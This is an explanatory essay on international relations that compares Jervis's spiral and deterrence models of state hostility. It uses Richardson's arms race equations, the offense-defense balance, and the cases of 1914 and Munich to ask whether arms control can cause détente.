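# Spiral Model and Deterrence Model: Can Arms Control Cause Détente?

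## The two models and the question they divide

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two accounts of why states become and stay enemies. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, compared them in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, each state arms because it wants to be safe, its arms frighten the other, and hostility grows out of the competition. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state arms to get something that others will not give up, and it presses harder when they look weak. The choice between the models bears directly on arms control, which means agreed or reciprocated limits on building, deploying or using military capabilities.

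Suppose two analysts in the same foreign ministry watch a rival country build missiles. They have the same satellite photographs and agree on the count. Someone proposes that both countries freeze their missile forces. One analyst thinks the rival is building out of fear, so a freeze should reduce that fear and improve relations. Her colleague thinks the rival is building because it means to take a disputed province. In that case, the rival would still want the province under a freeze, and it might move sooner if it mistook the offer for weakness. More photographs will not settle the disagreement, because either motive could lead the rival to build missiles.

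### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Scholars of international politics say that states live in anarchy, meaning only that no authority above them makes and enforces law. A state has no police to call when it is attacked and no court to enforce the promises it receives. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states that all prefer the existing order can therefore fail to keep the peace they want. Even a well-meaning government cannot bind its successors, so its neighbours have to consider what a later government might do with the army it has today.

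Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Britain and Russia were competing. The writer worked out what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither would. He admitted that if both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, yet he still favoured building.

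John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side without belonging to a larger unit fear attack and domination, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues. In what is now standard usage, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack.

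Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. A navy can alarm other countries even if it is meant only for protection. When Britain and Japan discussed naval disarmament between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, and he may well have meant it. But Britain had long needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade or cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

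The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same trap in 1951 but explained it differently. According to *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler 2008), Herz thought fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced the problem to a failure of imagination, in which people who know they mean no harm cannot enter into the fear that others have of them. Butterfield called this the "irreducible dilemma". The difference has some bearing on remedies, since a government that has failed to notice how it looks from abroad could in principle learn, but one that fully understands its rival's fear may still see no safe way to relieve it.

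Booth and Wheeler also divide the dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret its rival's preparations as defensive or offensive. It must then respond, either with deterrent threats or with reassurance, which is action meant to convince the rival that the government does not intend to attack or dominate it. The analysts in the foreign ministry disagree about the interpretation, and their advice about the freeze follows from that. Once a government firmly concludes that its rival is a threat, Booth and Wheeler say, it faces a strategic challenge rather than a dilemma, although its conclusion may be wrong.

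The two possible answers are "security seeker" and "greedy state." A security seeker arms because it is afraid and would accept the existing order if it felt safe. A greedy state, which many writers call revisionist, wants to expand or dominate for reasons other than safety. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, chose "greedy" over the more familiar "expansionist" because a frightened state may also want territory, for instance as a buffer against invasion. Glaser also distrusts the label "status quo state" because a state that is content with its borders may still start a war to protect them.

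Conduct alone therefore seldom shows whether a state is an aggressor or a security seeker. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. If behaviour were enough to tell them apart, governments in a security dilemma would presumably recognise their situation and try to cope with it. He also regards the categories as rough. Nearly every state would improve its position if it could do so with little sacrifice and no risk, and aggressive states differ in how much sacrifice and danger they will accept. Some security seekers, moreover, cannot be satisfied. If each of two states feels safe only with the larger army, they cannot both feel safe, even though both want security.

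### The models as Jervis set them out

The third chapter of Jervis's 1976 book contrasts the two models and opens with rival views of the Cold War. In the spiral model, a state that cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions buys arms as a precaution. The neighbour, equally unsure, assumes the worst and arms in turn. The first state knows that its own purchases were defensive and assumes that everyone else knows it too, so it attributes the neighbour's purchases to ill will. It infers aggression from the other side's weapons but, in a line from the chapter quoted in Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, "does not apply this reasoning to its own behavior". Each round of buying confirms the suspicion that prompted it, and disagreements that the two might once have settled become tests of survival. Anyone who believes this account will recommend conciliation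 and restraint, which means choosing, alone or by agreement, not to build a capability one could have built.

Misperception explains a lot of the hostility in that account, but a spiral can also occur without it. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes the case of a government that knows its arms will alarm the other side and expects a hostile reply, but arms anyway because it sees no other way to be safe. He calls this a security dilemma conflict and reserves "spiral model" for conflicts caused by misperception. The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to end a spiral by explaining it to the participants. It matters less to the question of whether restraint can improve relations, because arming comes before the hostility in both cases, and "spiral model" can reasonably cover both.

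In the deterrence model, a greedy state faces others that are content with the status quo. The main danger is that it comes to believe they lack strength or will. If they offer a concession to calm it, it concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands backed by new threats. Eventually the defenders decide they have conceded enough and say so, but the greedy state no longer believes them. It goes too far and war follows, because the defenders thought concessions would satisfy it and it thought their final warning was a bluff. People who accept this model therefore recommend standing firm early.

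Glaser lists the deterrence model's assumptions about the adversary. The adversary wants to expand a great deal, has few interests in common with the defender, and understands that the defender has no aggressive intentions toward it. It also reads concessions as weakness and treats a retreat on one issue as evidence about all the others. Most of the argument against reassurance depends on the adversary already knowing that the defender is harmless. A state that is not afraid of attack gains nothing from a promise that it will not be attacked, except perhaps learning that the other side is anxious to avoid a fight.

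Jervis wrote simply of "deterrence", as Van Evera observes in lecture notes from 2017, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. Van Evera added "model" because the ideas that Jervis collected under the word amount to one. Glaser complains that readers mistake the deterrence model for deterrence theory in general, which offers little guidance on how greedy an adversary is or how it will react to a concession. Someone can believe that nuclear threats prevent nuclear attack and also that fear is driving a particular arms race.

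### Which way the cause runs

In the spiral model, arms cause hostility. Weapons create fear, fear turns into enmity, and enmity leads states to acquire more weapons. In the deterrence model, states arm because they already have hostile aims. Jervis drew this contrast in 2001 when he wrote that under a security dilemma the interaction between states "generates strife rather than merely revealing" a clash of goals.

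The two causal directions are hard to tell apart because in both, arsenals and ill will rise together and each side's moves provoke the other's. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, warns that a spiral of threats does not prove the spiral model, because the escalation may reflect a conflict that already exists. He thinks this was true of the United States and Japan in the 1930s. Tension mounted step by step until the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor, and there were misperceptions along the way. But Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, the United States preferred fighting to accepting that dominance, and the exchange of threats mostly brought this conflict into the open.

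Historians can disagree about the direction of causation even when they agree about the events. Jervis's example is the Seven Years' War between Britain and France. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the war and that the two governments escalated a trivial dispute while sincerely trying to resolve it, each growing more suspicious as it countered the other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that mastery of North America had been at stake from the beginning. He thought the fighting started small because each side underestimated the other's willingness to fight and expected to win easily. Jervis does not choose between them, saying that this would require detailed research and answers to several hypothetical questions, chiefly about what each government would have settled for.

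### What arms control might do

Arms control could have any of three effects on a rivalry, and people who argue about whether it "works" often have different ones in mind. First, it might make a crisis safer without reducing hostility. If neither side can destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack, neither has to fire early for fear of losing its own. Second, it might cause détente, a lasting fall in political hostility, as distinct from a fall in weapons. Third, it might merely record a détente that politics has already brought about. In that case, the leaders settle their quarrel or a new government drops the old aims, and the treaty disposes of weapons that no longer have much purpose. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that all of these ideas were in circulation by around 1960.

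The spiral and deterrence models disagree chiefly about whether arms control can cause détente. A supporter of the deterrence model, who sees the rival as greedy, can still want safer crises, since even a greedy state does not want to stumble into a nuclear war. A supporter of the spiral model, who sees the rival as frightened, can accept that some treaties only ratify a change that happened elsewhere. They disagree about a freeze between two states that are still hostile. In the spiral model, arms produce hostility, so a freeze removes one of its causes. In the deterrence model, hostility produces the arms, so a freeze leaves the cause in place and may do harm if the greedy state takes it for weakness.

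A treaty followed by warmer relations is therefore weak evidence for the spiral model, because the signing and the friendlier speeches can come in the same few years whether the treaty caused détente or resulted from it. To tell which happened, one has to ask whether the political change was under way before the negotiators agreed, and whether it would have continued without the agreement.

Both models can be right, each about a different rivalry. Jervis wrote in 1988 that the heated argument between the two camps was less about rival theories than about what particular states intended. In the 1976 chapter he had already gathered evidence against each model as a universal rule. He also paired each model with a world war, and the summer of 1914 became the emblem of the spiral model and Munich the emblem of the deterrence model. He later cautioned that neither war fits its model closely.

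The two models do not cover every case. Van Evera's notes for MIT OpenCourseWare allow for rivals that respond well to both threats and inducements, and for rivals that respond badly to both; the choice of model is decisive only when one policy would help and the other would make things worse. Glaser thinks both models also overlook states that are greedy and insecure at once.

Jervis ends the chapter with practical advice, which Domsalla quotes. People debating policy towards an adversary should ask what behaviour by the adversary they would accept as evidence against their view of it. They should also work out how it would respond to their policy if that view were wrong. In the foreign ministry, the analyst who favours the freeze would have to say what a greedy rival would do under it, and her colleague would have to say how a frightened one would respond if the offer were refused.

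## How arms competition can create hostility

The analyst who favours the freeze thinks that two states seeking only security can become enemies by arming. State A buys tanks as a precaution, which frightens state B into buying tanks too. Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) quotes the Chinese political scientist Shiping Tang as saying that both states keep accumulating power because they treat it as a means to security.

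So far A and B have an arms race but no hostility. Hostility begins because A assumes B knows that A's tanks are defensive, and so takes B's reply as proof that B was hostile all along. B then reasons the same way about A.

On this reasoning, even a complaint is evidence of guilt. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the treaty that created NATO, where two speakers implied that the Soviet Union would object only if it planned aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the senators that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear.

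A government that thinks this way will also believe that the only drawback of arms is their price. When in doubt, it will buy more, because it does not see that more arms could make it less safe.

A little suspicion can be enough to start a spiral. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse a game in which each state chooses between a peaceful and a hawkish course without knowing what kind of rival it faces. Suppose, for example, that each state gets 1 point if both hold back, 0 if both arm, 0.5 if it arms while the other holds back, and −4 if it holds back while the other arms. A security seeker likes mutual restraint best. But if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival is greedy and will arm regardless, it does better to arm, even if it is sure that a security-seeking rival would hold back. The rival makes the same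 calculation, so both arm. If a state that holds back while the other arms loses 1 point instead of 4, the threshold rises to one in three.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for the causes of war while he was serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, quotes his remark that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". According to Poast, a political scientist who has summarised Jervis's chapter on the two models, Jervis took up this idea when he set out the spiral model. If x and y are the arms of two countries, the equations are:

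dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a country's arms are growing. In the first equation, ky is the country's reaction to its rival's arms, and a nervous country has a large k. −ax is the restraint from expense and fatigue, which increases with the country's own arsenal. The constant g is grievance, positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one. For the second country, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explains that g and h represent feelings about "the treaty-situation", not about arms.

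The arms race settles at a fixed level when ab exceeds kl. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first country's arms will eventually rise by k/a units, the point at which the extra drag cancels the extra fear. If the second country then responds to that increase, it adds l/b units for each of those units, or kl/ab in total. Each round of reactions is therefore smaller than the last if kl/ab is below one, and larger if it is above one.

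### Two races and what a cut does to them

Suppose first that both countries have a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 1, with time measured in years, and that they start with equal arms. Their arms then stay equal, and the two equations reduce to dx/dt = 1 − 0.5x. Arms grow when they are below 2 and shrink when they are above it, so they settle at 2. If the two governments agree to cut to 1 but are free to rearm afterwards, arms start growing again at 0.5 a year, and within three years the countries have rebuilt more than three-quarters of what they cut.

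The cut fails because it removed weapons but not the grievance. If g fell to 0.5, arms would settle at 1 without any agreement, and if g fell to zero, arms would eventually fall to zero too. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University's mathematics department, quotes Richardson as saying that "mutual disarmament without satisfaction is not permanent". A treaty with inspections could hold arms at 1, but both governments would want to build more for as long as it lasted. A believer in the deterrence model would find support in this case, since the political quarrel has to change before the weapons will stay down.

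If a stays at 1 but k = 1.2 and g = −1, the countries are more easily frightened, but they have no quarrel and are content with things as they are. The equations reduce to dx/dt = 0.2x − 1. Arms remain constant at exactly 5, but any departure from 5 grows. If the countries start at 6, their arms reach about 10 after eight years and keep rising. If they start at 4, their arms fall almost to zero in the same period. A cut from 6 to 4 therefore has a lasting effect without enforcement, because at the lower level each side's reductions make the other less afraid.

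A cut ends the race only if it brings arms below the threshold. A cut from 6 to 5.5 leaves them above it and only delays the race by about three and a half years. One country could end the race alone. If it cut from 6 to 3 while its rival stayed at 6, their combined arms would be 9, below the combined threshold of 10, and both would eventually disarm. But the country that had cut would rearm quickly at first, because its rival's arsenal would still frighten it. Real governments also cannot know where the threshold is.

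Richardson concluded from races like this one, in which two contented countries arm without limit, that an outsider can easily mistake a large k for a large g, because the outsider sees only that both countries are arming. He suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness". He also tried a version of the model in which each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals instead of to the size of its rival's. That race always settles, so two governments that wanted only to keep up with each other would not arm without limit.

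### Making grievance depend on arms

Neither of these cases is a full spiral, because Richardson holds grievance, g, fixed. The contented countries of the second case could bankrupt themselves buying arms without coming to dislike each other any more. The spiral model is the stronger claim that the rival's arms create the hostility, which requires g to grow with those arms.

The simplest way to write this is g = G + cy, where G is the part of the grievance unrelated to arms and c is the resentment that each unit of the rival's arms produces. The first equation becomes dx/dt = (k + c)y − ax + G. Resentment now adds to fear, so a race that would have levelled off may grow without limit. With a = 1 and k = 0.5, this happens once c exceeds 0.5.

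With a smaller c, arms control can improve relations, but not permanently. If c = 0.2 and G = 0.6, arms settle at 2 and grievance at 1, as in the first case. If a treaty then holds both countries' arms at 1, grievance falls to 0.8. If the treaty lapses, arms and grievance return to their earlier levels.

This dispute is hard to settle with military budgets because only the sum of k and c appears in the equation. A historian with only arms figures cannot tell whether a country fears its rival or is growing to hate it. That requires evidence of what people felt, such as diplomatic papers and newspapers.

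Grievances may also build up over time. *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race* adds a "memory" to Richardson's model, in which countries remember only part of their past experience of each other. If that is right, relations could stay bad for some years after a successful arms cut, and observers might decide too early that restraint had failed. Chadwick, in *International System Drift*, instead changes the reaction coefficient k, which he thinks should be conflict minus cooperation. Trade, for instance, would then make a country less sensitive to its neighbour's arms.

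### Richardson's test

Richardson tried his equations on the budgets of the two alliances that went to war in 1914, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined military spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the alliances had the same constants, so that he could add the two equations, and he counted trade between them as negative armament. The yearly increase in total spending should then rise in a straight line with the total. He had only four points, but they lay very close to a line, which reached zero growth at a total of about £195 million. Richardson took that figure to be the amount of military spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset, and they were already spending £4 million more than that in 1909.

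This is weaker evidence than it looks. The slope of the line estimates only k − a, the difference between reaction and drag. The same line would appear if the alliances had ignored each other and every budget had grown in proportion to its own size. Smith points out that pressure from a country's own arms industry or a common response to a third country could produce this kind of growth. Adding the budgets together also hides what individual countries did. German spending was slightly lower in 1911 than in 1909, then rose by about 40 per cent between 1912 and 1913.

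Smith reports limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan seemed to fit between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself noted that some wars had no arms race before them, and he said that describing large groups of people with such equations was a caricature. The equations are most useful for working out what would follow if fear drove an arms race.

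### When arming frightens other states

The equations don't explain why one country reacts strongly to its neighbour's arms and another hardly reacts at all. In his 1978 article, Jervis identifies two conditions that account for much of this difference.

One factor is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with how easy it is to defend and hold it. Jervis asks two questions about this balance. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, each reply can be smaller than the purchase that provoked it, and the race dies down, as it does in Richardson's model when kl is less than ab. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait. If striking first is better, a crisis can become a war between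 two states that both wanted peace, because neither can risk letting the other strike first.

The other condition is differentiation, or how well outsiders can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Forts cannot cross a border, so if A can protect itself with them, B is no worse off. B also learns about A's intentions, because A would have to buy something else to attack, which would give B time to prepare. Jervis thinks that a strong defence only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between the two kinds of arms comes close to abolishing it. Together, the two conditions give four combinations.

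| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous: security seekers buy the same arms as greedy states and may strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The security dilemma remains, but both sides can be safe if neither demands too much. Most of history fits here. |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Security seekers can arm differently from greedy states and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable: security seekers have no reason to buy offensive arms, and greedy states give themselves away. |

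People have long disputed whether weapons can be classed as offensive or defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could still recognise the clear cases on either side, even without a sharp line between them. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon but concedes a good deal to Madariaga. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. A state seeking security may need offensive forces to retake lost ground or help a distant ally. Greedy states also build forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could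 not come to their aid.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual labels of offensive and defensive. When neither side can protect its cities, each relies on the threat to retaliate. A defence that shields one side's cities then threatens the other side, because the shielded side could attack without fearing retaliation. Jervis saw missile-carrying submarines as the nearest thing to a purely defensive nuclear force. Their missiles were probably too inaccurate in 1978 to destroy many military targets, and the submarines were no use for hunting the other side's submarines. Each side could build as many as it wanted without giving the other a military reason to respond, so k in Richardson's model would fall towards zero.

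If these conditions matter, an agreement can make attack harder for both sides as well as reduce the number of weapons. Jervis's example is the naval agreements from the Washington conference of 1922. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. The Japanese fleet was too small to win far from home, and the American fleet would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases. Each side gave up some ability to attack in return for greater safety. By 1941, however, Japan wanted Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and no division of ships and bases could make both countries secure.

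Believers in either the spiral model or the deterrence model can expect more wars when attack has the advantage, so a shift towards attack is not by itself evidence for the spiral model. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) questions whether such an advantage always makes things worse, and sets out the usual reasons for thinking it does. Contented states have more to fear from one another and more reason to strike first, and greedy states find conquest easier and attempt it more often.

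### Three ways into a spiral

Some spirals result from governments' mistakes, not only from weapons and geography. Van Evera distinguishes three types of spiral by what a government understands when it threatens its rival. In the security dilemma conflict, the government knows that its arms will cause alarm, while the other two types result from mistakes.

In a spiral of threats, a government tries to frighten its rival because it believes frightened states give in. When the rival becomes more hostile instead, the government decides the threat was too mild and makes a stronger one. Van Evera's examples of people who thought this way include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and the American air force general Curtis LeMay. His remedy is for governments to learn that states under threat are more likely to resist than to join the side threatening them.

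In a spiral of ignorance, a government does not realise that it is threatening anyone. In 1950, American forces advanced through Korea towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Washington did not grasp that China considered it vital to keep them away from the border. Such a government mistakes the other side's hostility for unprovoked malice and becomes hostile in return. Van Evera recommends that states study how they look to others and stop telling themselves a flattering version of their own past.

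Restraint would have to work differently in each of these spirals. In a security dilemma conflict, both governments already understand the problem, so an agreement has to leave each of them safer than arming would. In a spiral of threats, the government could improve matters by stopping its threats, but it will not want to until it gives up its theory of how other states behave. If a government does not realize it is frightening others, a candid conversation may help more than a treaty.

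### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the standard example of a spiral. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. A month later Austria-Hungary, with German support, declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised in support of Serbia, Germany declared war on Russia and then on France, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after Germany invaded Belgium.

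Sir Edward Grey, British Foreign Secretary when the First World War began, later blamed the arms race for the war. As Acemoglu and Wolitzky summarise his account, each side took the other's arms purchases before 1914 as hostile acts, which led to more arms, tighter alliances and aggressive posturing. They also describe a widespread view among scholars that no European leader really wanted a major war and that the powers "sleepwalked" into one. Grey was hardly a neutral witness, since blaming armaments in general spares the governments that bought them, including his own.

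Jervis also attributes the speed of the crisis to European governments' belief that attack had the advantage, which they had drawn from Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck. Both sides thought that whoever moved first could get far enough into enemy territory to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Jervis thinks that even a contented Germany, with France on one side and Russia on the other, would almost have had to plan, as it did, to defeat one of them quickly before turning to the other. The same governments, facing the same enemies, rushed to attack on land but prepared their fleets for defence at the start of the war, because everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns favoured the defender at sea.

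European leaders in 1914 were wrong to think that attackers would have the advantage on land, where trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defence. If they had understood this, Jervis argues, Europe would have belonged in the "doubly stable" category of his table. Van Evera calls such errors illusions of offense dominance and admits that their causes are unclear. They are a problem for arms control because a treaty that limits weapons cannot easily correct what generals believe about them.

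The strongest evidence from July suggests that slower mobilisation plans might have given diplomats more time. The case that the arms race had made the powers enemies in the first place is weaker. The same alliances and much the same war plans existed during the crises of the preceding years, which ended without a general war, and Jervis admits that his theory cannot easily explain this. Richardson's equations fit the budgets well, but this adds little because he cited Grey and, as Smith observes, the equations captured what many people already believed about the causes of the war.

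A more basic objection is that Germany may have been a greedy state. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that its leaders knowingly risked a general war in pursuit of dominance in Europe. Jervis accepts that Germany's ill-chosen policy explains much of the enmity between Britain and Germany, but he blames both countries for the naval race. Grey told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. In Jervis's view, Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

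Jervis also thinks it partly misleading to ask whether Germany fought to expand or to protect itself, because if attack had the advantage, war looked like the best way to do both. He wrote in 1988 that Austria and Germany attacked largely because they thought events were moving against them, which either a frightened state or a greedy one could have believed. British officials had disagreed about German intentions. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office warned in a 1907 memorandum that Germany might be seeking dominance, and his colleague Thomas Sanderson replied that Crowe had judged Germany too harshly. British policy was closer to Crowe's view, and Jervis concluded that we still cannot be sure that view was correct.

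## How hostility can drive armament, and why restraint may then fail

The analyst who opposes the freeze thinks the rival wanted the disputed province before it built any missiles. In the deterrence model, once a greedy state like this is armed, it has to find out how much others will let it take. It therefore tests them with a demand small enough to drop if they firmly refuse.

One concession can lead to a much larger demand. Suppose a greedy state would gain 1 point if the defender gave up a province, while a war over it would leave the greedy state 3 points worse off. The greedy state will demand the province only if it puts the chance of a fight below one in four. At first it sees a one in two chance that the defender is resolute and would fight, so it asks for something minor instead. An irresolute defender would grant the minor demand four times in five, while a resolute one, which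 worries about precedents, would grant it one time in five. If the defender grants it, the greedy state lowers its estimate that the defender is resolute to one in five and demands the province.

The defender now recognizes the danger and warns that it will fight. But an irresolute government might issue the same warning as a bluff, so the greedy state has little reason to revise its estimate of the defender's resolve. It goes ahead, and if the defender meant its warning, there is a war. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (Winter 1982–83) gives a psychological reason why late warnings fail. People are slow to change their image of someone, so a government known for giving way may have to run an obvious risk, or fight, before others believe it. Jervis calls this explanation plausible but says it still lacks empirical evidence.

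Van Evera, in his notes for MIT OpenCourseWare, counts two misperceptions in this sequence. The conciliator wrongly expects a concession to improve the greedy state's behaviour, and the greedy state later wrongly expects the conciliator not to carry out its threats. He counts only one in the spiral model, where a government wrongly expects punishment to make the other side behave better. The conciliator's mistake does not cause a war by itself. If the greedy state believes the final warning, its demands stop and the conciliator loses only what it has already given away. A government that has conceded too much can therefore still avoid war if it makes its warning believable, perhaps by stationing troops in the province.

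Van Evera thinks that some concessions do not embolden the state that receives them, and that much depends on whether its claim looks legitimate. If the minor demand had seemed fair enough for a resolute government to grant it three times in five, the greedy state would still have put the chance that it faced a resolute government at about 43 per cent after getting its way, and would have left the province alone. Concessions are riskier when they go to a strong state, which will more readily attribute them to its threats than to the justice of its case, or when they hand over land or resources that make the next conquest easier. Some aggressors do not know that they are aggressors. Van Evera's example is the Germany of Wilhelm II, which he thinks forgot each aggressive act as soon as it had committed it. Such a state may take a concession as its due and draw no conclusion about the other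 side's resolve.

Both models can also apply to a single quarrel. In his notes on spirals for MIT OpenCourseWare, Van Evera describes a government that bullies a rival because it thinks the rival is a coward, a belief that earlier appeasement may have encouraged. The rival then resists, and a spiral begins. He expects the spiral to develop slowly, if at all, because the bully knows it is doing harm and learns from the resistance that it misjudged its victim.

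### Munich and 1939

Defenders of the deterrence model usually cite the 1930s. In September 1938 Adolf Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. At Munich, Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take it. Czechoslovakia, which had no seat at the conference, lost most of its border fortifications along with the land. In March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and Britain and France promised to defend Poland. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later.

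The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, made the conciliator's mistake of applying the spiral model to a greedy state. Jervis notes that the British thought German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, a belief they drew partly from the First World War. The American writer Patrick Glynn also blames lessons drawn from that war. According to a 1992 Publishers Weekly review, his book *Closing Pandora's Box* argues that people came to blame the war on an arms race and looked to disarmament for peace, and that these assumptions kept Western leaders from seeing the threat from Nazi Germany.

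Munich was a mixed case under Van Evera's conditions. Germany's claim to the Sudetenland looked more legitimate than most, because the region's German-speaking majority could appeal to the principle of self-determination. But Germany was strong, and the fortifications it gained were the kind of asset that makes the next demand easier to enforce.

Hitler's mistake is harder to identify. Jervis wrote in 1988 that Hitler doubted in the summer of 1939 whether Britain would fight. In the earlier article, Jervis wrote that by September Hitler expected Britain and France to fight, but to stop once Poland had fallen. If so, he believed the threat but misjudged how long Britain would keep fighting. Winston Churchill had told a German diplomat in 1938 that a war, once begun, would go on to the bitter end, but he was not in the government. Hitler's expectation was not absurd, since even in 1940, while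 France was falling, the British Cabinet spent two days debating whether to open talks with Germany.

Jervis warned in 1988 that the two models "only approximate the cases that inspired them". The deterrence model implies that Britain and France could have prevented the Second World War by standing firm early enough. Jervis thinks war was inevitable even if each side had understood the other, because both preferred fighting to making the concessions that peace required. Britain and France would have fought much earlier and on better terms if they had read Hitler correctly, though he might also have found a way to improve his own terms if he had understood them. The appeasers were wrong about Hitler, and so were their critics, who did not see that only a war could stop him. Jervis remarks that A. J. P. Taylor is almost the only historian to portray a Hitler who could have been deterred, an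 opportunist misled by Western acquiescence.

The spiral model fits 1914 no better. The governments may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately, and Jervis suspects that Germany would have gone to war even if it had known it would face Britain as well as France and Russia. He thinks, though, that the governments would have held back if they had foreseen four years of fighting. They misjudged war itself, and clearing up each side's fears about the other's motives would not have corrected that.

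Munich is also not a close precedent for arms control, because Britain and France gave up another country's land there and limited nobody's weapons. The naval agreement of 1935 is closer. In it, Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British fleet. Chamberlain and Hitler cited the agreement in the declaration they signed after Munich, as a sign that their peoples never wanted to fight each other again. Hitler renounced it seven months later, when his fleet was still well below the limit. The agreement had constrained him little, since his plans depended on the army and the air force, and it had not changed his aims.

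Britain also practised some restraint on its own. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, argued that a stable economy would itself help to deter an aggressor, and that it required fairly low military spending. Churchill wanted a much larger army. Jervis observes that neither side of this argument tried as hard as it could have to find out what would impress Hitler.

### What a limit on arms leaves in place

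If states arm because they have hostile aims, a treaty that limits weapons will not change those aims. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, makes this case about Russia and China. He argues that arms control treats "the symptoms rather than the cause", and he quotes Ronald Reagan as saying that countries do not mistrust each other because they are armed but arm because they mistrust each other. The quotation supports his case less than he thinks, because security seekers caught in a spiral also arm out of mistrust. Trachtenberg needs the stronger claim that Russia and China arm because they want to displace the United States.

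The strategist Colin Gray traces the problem to the motives of those who acquire and use weapons. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), he recalls that the emperor Marcian banned the export of arms to the barbarians in 455. Gray supposes that the ban inconvenienced the Huns, and he expects modern agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles to achieve no more.

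An arms limit can be useful even if it only inconveniences a greedy state. A state that lacks the missiles to take a province may have to leave it alone, even if it still wants it. A believer in the deterrence model should therefore welcome a limit that binds the rival and holds. The objection is that a greedy state will not accept such a limit, or will find a way around it. An agreement might then leave the defender worse off than if it had never signed, in three ways.

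The rival may cheat. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that the United States complies strictly with its treaties while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. Keith Payne adds in the foreword that Washington is slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Dodge, Payne and Trachtenberg all write for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, but writers who favour arms control acknowledge many of the violations too. In *No Losers*, Perkovich lists a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a Russian missile that broke the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces, and incomplete compliance with the convention on biological weapons.

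Perkovich also notes that the Soviet Union later corrected the radar violation, and that the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying with it. He thinks states may cheat because the military balance has moved against them since they signed. A frightened state could cheat for that reason as easily as a greedy one. Cheating therefore shows that the defender needs good inspections and a plan for violations, but it is much weaker evidence of the rival's aims.

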